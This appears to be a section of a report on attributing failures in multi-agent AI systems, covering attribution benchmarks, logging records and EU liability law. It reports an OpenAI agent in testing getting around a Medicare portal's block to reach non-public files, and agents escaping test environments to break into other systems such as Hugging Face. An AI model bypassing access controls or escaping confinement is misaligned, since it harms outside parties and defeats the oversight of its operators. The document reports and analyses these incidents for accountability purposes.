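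Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The labeling took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

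The researchers then gave language models the logs all at once, one step at a time, or in halves, with the model repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Later methods do much better by reconstructing how information moved between agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, EMFA. It traces the wrong answer back to the steps that supplied its information and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then selects up to four suspect steps and has a model judge whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. The table compares EMFA's results on the two parts of Who&When with those of CHIEF, an earlier method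 that arranges the log as a graph of causes.

| Method | Right agent, hand-built system | Right step, hand-built system | Right agent, generated systems | Right step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Model reads the whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

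The differences between the top methods are small. Only 58 of the failures come from the hand-built system, so EMFA's lead over CHIEF in finding the step there amounts to two logs. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with each of three newer models, all four scores fell, perhaps because they had developed the method's prompts with GPT-4o.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) describes a method that traces handoffs and repeated details, such as an invoice number, back through the log. In the paper's main tests, it found the exact step more often than ten other methods, including CHIEF. It beat the best of them by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points and used 66–90% fewer tokens. The tests did not include EMFA, and Luo and colleagues gave their model the correct answers to the Who&When tasks, which EMFA did not have, so nobody yet knows which of the two is more accurate.

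#### The definition can change the culprit

Researchers also disagree about what makes a step decisive. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have saved the task. Under their rule, the booking agent is to blame if writing "Harbour View" without a number counts as a mistake. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead choose the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching the mistake, they choose the step at which it failed to do so. Under this rule, the payment agent would be to blame for the same logged failure if the company had told it to compare every account with the approved request.

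Both rules are reasonable for debugging, since each identifies something a developer could fix. But a company that wanted to divide losses by automated attribution would have to choose a rule first, and that choice could change which supplier pays.

#### Scores that overstate the skill

High scores on newer tests call for some caution. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting one error into each successful run. Researchers therefore know which step caused each failure, but the insertion can leave traces that reveal it. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one system the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, was right 58.8% of the time.

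Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its test because existing methods already find the faulty step in nearly all of them, but some of that success may come from traces like those Xu and Gao used. An operator who trains a fault-finder on artificial errors could get one that identifies the wrong step in real failures.

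None of these experiments adds an agent to an established team, and nearly all assume that each failure had one decisive step. An operator investigating a newcomer can replay the failed request through a copy of the old system, an option the tested methods lacked. EMFA names the wrong agent in about a quarter to a third of failures, so its results can help an investigator decide where to look first but are a poor basis for charging anyone for the damage.

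### Records that help

The cause of a failure is easier to find when the records include what each agent received as well as what it wrote. The invoice agent's payment order for a hotel in Auckland looks normal unless an investigator can also see the message it was answering. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with both kinds of record. Using the full record, their best log-analysis method identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% using only the agents' outputs. Also rerunning the system from suspected steps raised the share of steps correctly identified from 30% to 33%.

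For the Harbour View payment, five records would be particularly useful:

| Record | What it would show | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which running copy of the invoice agent chose Auckland | Technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents on the open internet |
| Version | Whether the supplier had changed the model or its instructions since the last correct payment | Ordinary software tools can track the company's own changes, but a vendor has to disclose its own |
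| Delegated authority | Who allowed the payment agent to spend €4,000, and on what | Mature standards cover this within one organisation, but cancelling authority across organisations is harder |
| Message provenance | Who wrote "Harbour View" and how the invoice agent interpreted it | AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logs of the chain of actions, while recording interpretations is a proposal |
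| Change approval | Who admitted the booking agent, and on which test results | The security standard ISO/IEC 27001 covers change management in general, but the company has to decide what to record about agents |

If all the company's agents log in to the bank through one shared account, the bank can't tell from its records which agent did what. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, linked to a named owner. They describe an organisation's inability to trace an agent to an accountable owner as a gap in its controls that it can close with existing technology.

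They also suggest logging what each agent inferred from a message. This would be the most useful record in the Harbour View case, because nobody disputed the wording of the message. The log would show that the invoice agent had found two matches and chosen the more recent one. However, a language model's explanation of its own choice may be inaccurate, so the log should also store the two matches.

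*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *governance graph*, which sets out in advance who may act, what others can observe, and how to record and review evidence. The framework is theoretical, but a company could get much of the benefit from a one-page approval form that lists the new agent's owner and version, the tests it passed, and the existing agents that took part in those tests.

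### Duties in the three tiers

The travel company can impose all these records on its own agents. Under singular governance, Reid and colleagues give the deploying organisation every control, including deciding who will be accountable. They recommend assigning accountability in advance to roles, such as the system's owner or the person with authority to approve it, so that nobody has to look for a culprit afterwards. If a vendor runs the model inside an agent, they regard the vendor and the company as jointly deploying that agent. Joint deployment describes who controls the agent, but the two still need a contract to settle how they share a loss.

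Under federated governance, each organisation keeps logs of its own agents, and these logs are of little use unless investigators can combine them. Reid and colleagues call for a shared identity system and records that each participant signs. A signature commits a participant to its version of events and makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't prove the version is true. The participants' agreement should also cover liability, disputes and incident reporting.

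Reid and colleagues add two measures that could have saved the €4,000. Both agents send a structured confirmation of the terms before a deal becomes final, and a waiting period then gives people time to cancel. If the Sydney hotel's agent had been required to confirm the account number, the mismatch would have appeared before any money was sent.

In open environments, where no authority can make agents identify themselves, an organisation can still label its own agents, give them credentials that others can check and share reports of incidents. But these steps don't identify outside agents whose operators decline to take them. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for agents, and could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A victim on such a network might know which agent caused a loss but have no person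 or organisation to claim against.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns most duties to either providers or deployers. A *provider* develops or commissions an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The travel company is the deployer of the invoice agent. If it built the booking agent itself, it may be both the provider and the deployer of that agent.

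The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications or assess whether a person can repay a loan. Paying hotel bills isn't on its list of high-risk uses, so these duties would not cover the Harbour View payment.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would affect an employer that already uses an agent to rank job applicants and adds a new agent to summarise the applications first. Under Article 26, the employer, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Under Article 25, the employer takes on the provider's duties if it makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with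 the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The employer might therefore become the provider of the ranking agent without changing its code. This could happen if the original provider had assessed the agent only on full applications and the summaries made its rankings less accurate. The Act does not separately define a multi-agent system, so it is arguable whether the system that changed is the ranking agent or the whole chain.

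The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act's original text also applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. An employer should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date. For most private operators, Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the duties began, unless their design later changes significantly. Replacing a model could end that exemption.

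The Act works mainly through fines and orders, and doesn't determine who compensates the travel company. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does provide for compensation, and covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. A company that has paid the wrong hotel must rely on its contracts and national law.

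Official guidance elsewhere is more specific about agents but less binding. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, and set points at which a person must approve an action. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on agentic AI covers security practice and doesn't settle liability. It describes an attacker who approves payments under a trusted agent's identity. In that case, an identity log would name the agent rather than the attacker.

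### The Medicare portal

A case soon tested Australia's arrangements. On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public medical spending when a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked it. The agent got around the block and reached non-public files, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Early reports named three other government sites as possibly affected, but later checks found only normal access to public information there, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*.

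OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 30 to tell the agency, a total of 84 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to checking the facts.

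The government also had problems. Its systems had failed to detect the breach, and the email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Services Australia took another five days to inform the Signals Directorate. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed further delays in Canberra.

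The case involved one agent and a website, so it is weak evidence about how to divide blame among several agents. It better supports the point that a record helps only if it reaches the party that needs it. OpenAI could trace the activity to its own agent once it looked, while the agency whose portal the agent had entered had to wait for an email. An agreement naming a contact and a reporting deadline would have helped, but none applied because the agent had come from the open internet.

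Legal responsibility is less clear than the cause. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but such offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and no report suggests that anyone told the agent to break in. A government taskforce is examining whether anyone committed an offence and whether the law suits cases like this. Its findings will inform planned legislation on AI standards.

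Europe's rules might not have produced an earlier warning. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. It doesn't require them to tell the owner of the affected website. The Act's definition of a serious incident also focuses on outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so it may not cover an agent that reads aggregate statistics and file names.

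### The Commission's planned investigations

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, in what may be a test of the AI Act. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research, according to an October report in The Next Web. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The dispute is likely to be about whether a test that its designers meant to confine becomes a real-world test when the agents reach someone else's computers.

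Hugging Face had no part in the test and could not refuse it, which is a good reason to read the exemption narrowly. A developer could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as something a company plans, and that an escape is an accident. If the Commission's view prevails, it can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the exemption applies, the victims would have to rely on other laws.

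### Whether existing law is enough

One view is that courts already have the tools they need. They routinely divide losses among several careless parties and don't let a company blame its equipment. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong fare information from its website chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Product Liability Directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. On this view, special rules for agents would soon be outdated and might give companies a new way to avoid ordinary duties.

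This argument works well for the Sydney hotel, which can claim from the travel company without knowing that any agent was involved, but less well for the travel company itself. To win a negligence claim against the supplier, the company would have to show that the supplier failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. The supplier can answer that its agent had worked for two years and that the company changed the input. The company can't use the Directive's help with evidence, because it has no claim under the Directive.

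Diffuse causation is a harder problem for existing law. Reid and colleagues point out that some harms come from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor for a victim to claim against. They leave the legal answer to lawmakers and scholars, but the Knight Capital case suggests one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million for lacking adequate controls on its market access. Because a specific rule already required those controls, the regulator didn't have to decide which technician was most at fault. A similar duty to test and record the entry of new agents would give courts something to enforce when they can't identify a culprit.

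Until such a duty exists, companies that know one another can agree in advance how to share a loss that nobody can explain. The travel company and the invoice agent's supplier might decide that the company bears the first €1,000 and that they split the rest equally. For the Harbour View payment, the company would lose €2,500 and the supplier €1,500, and neither would have to prove which agent was wrong.
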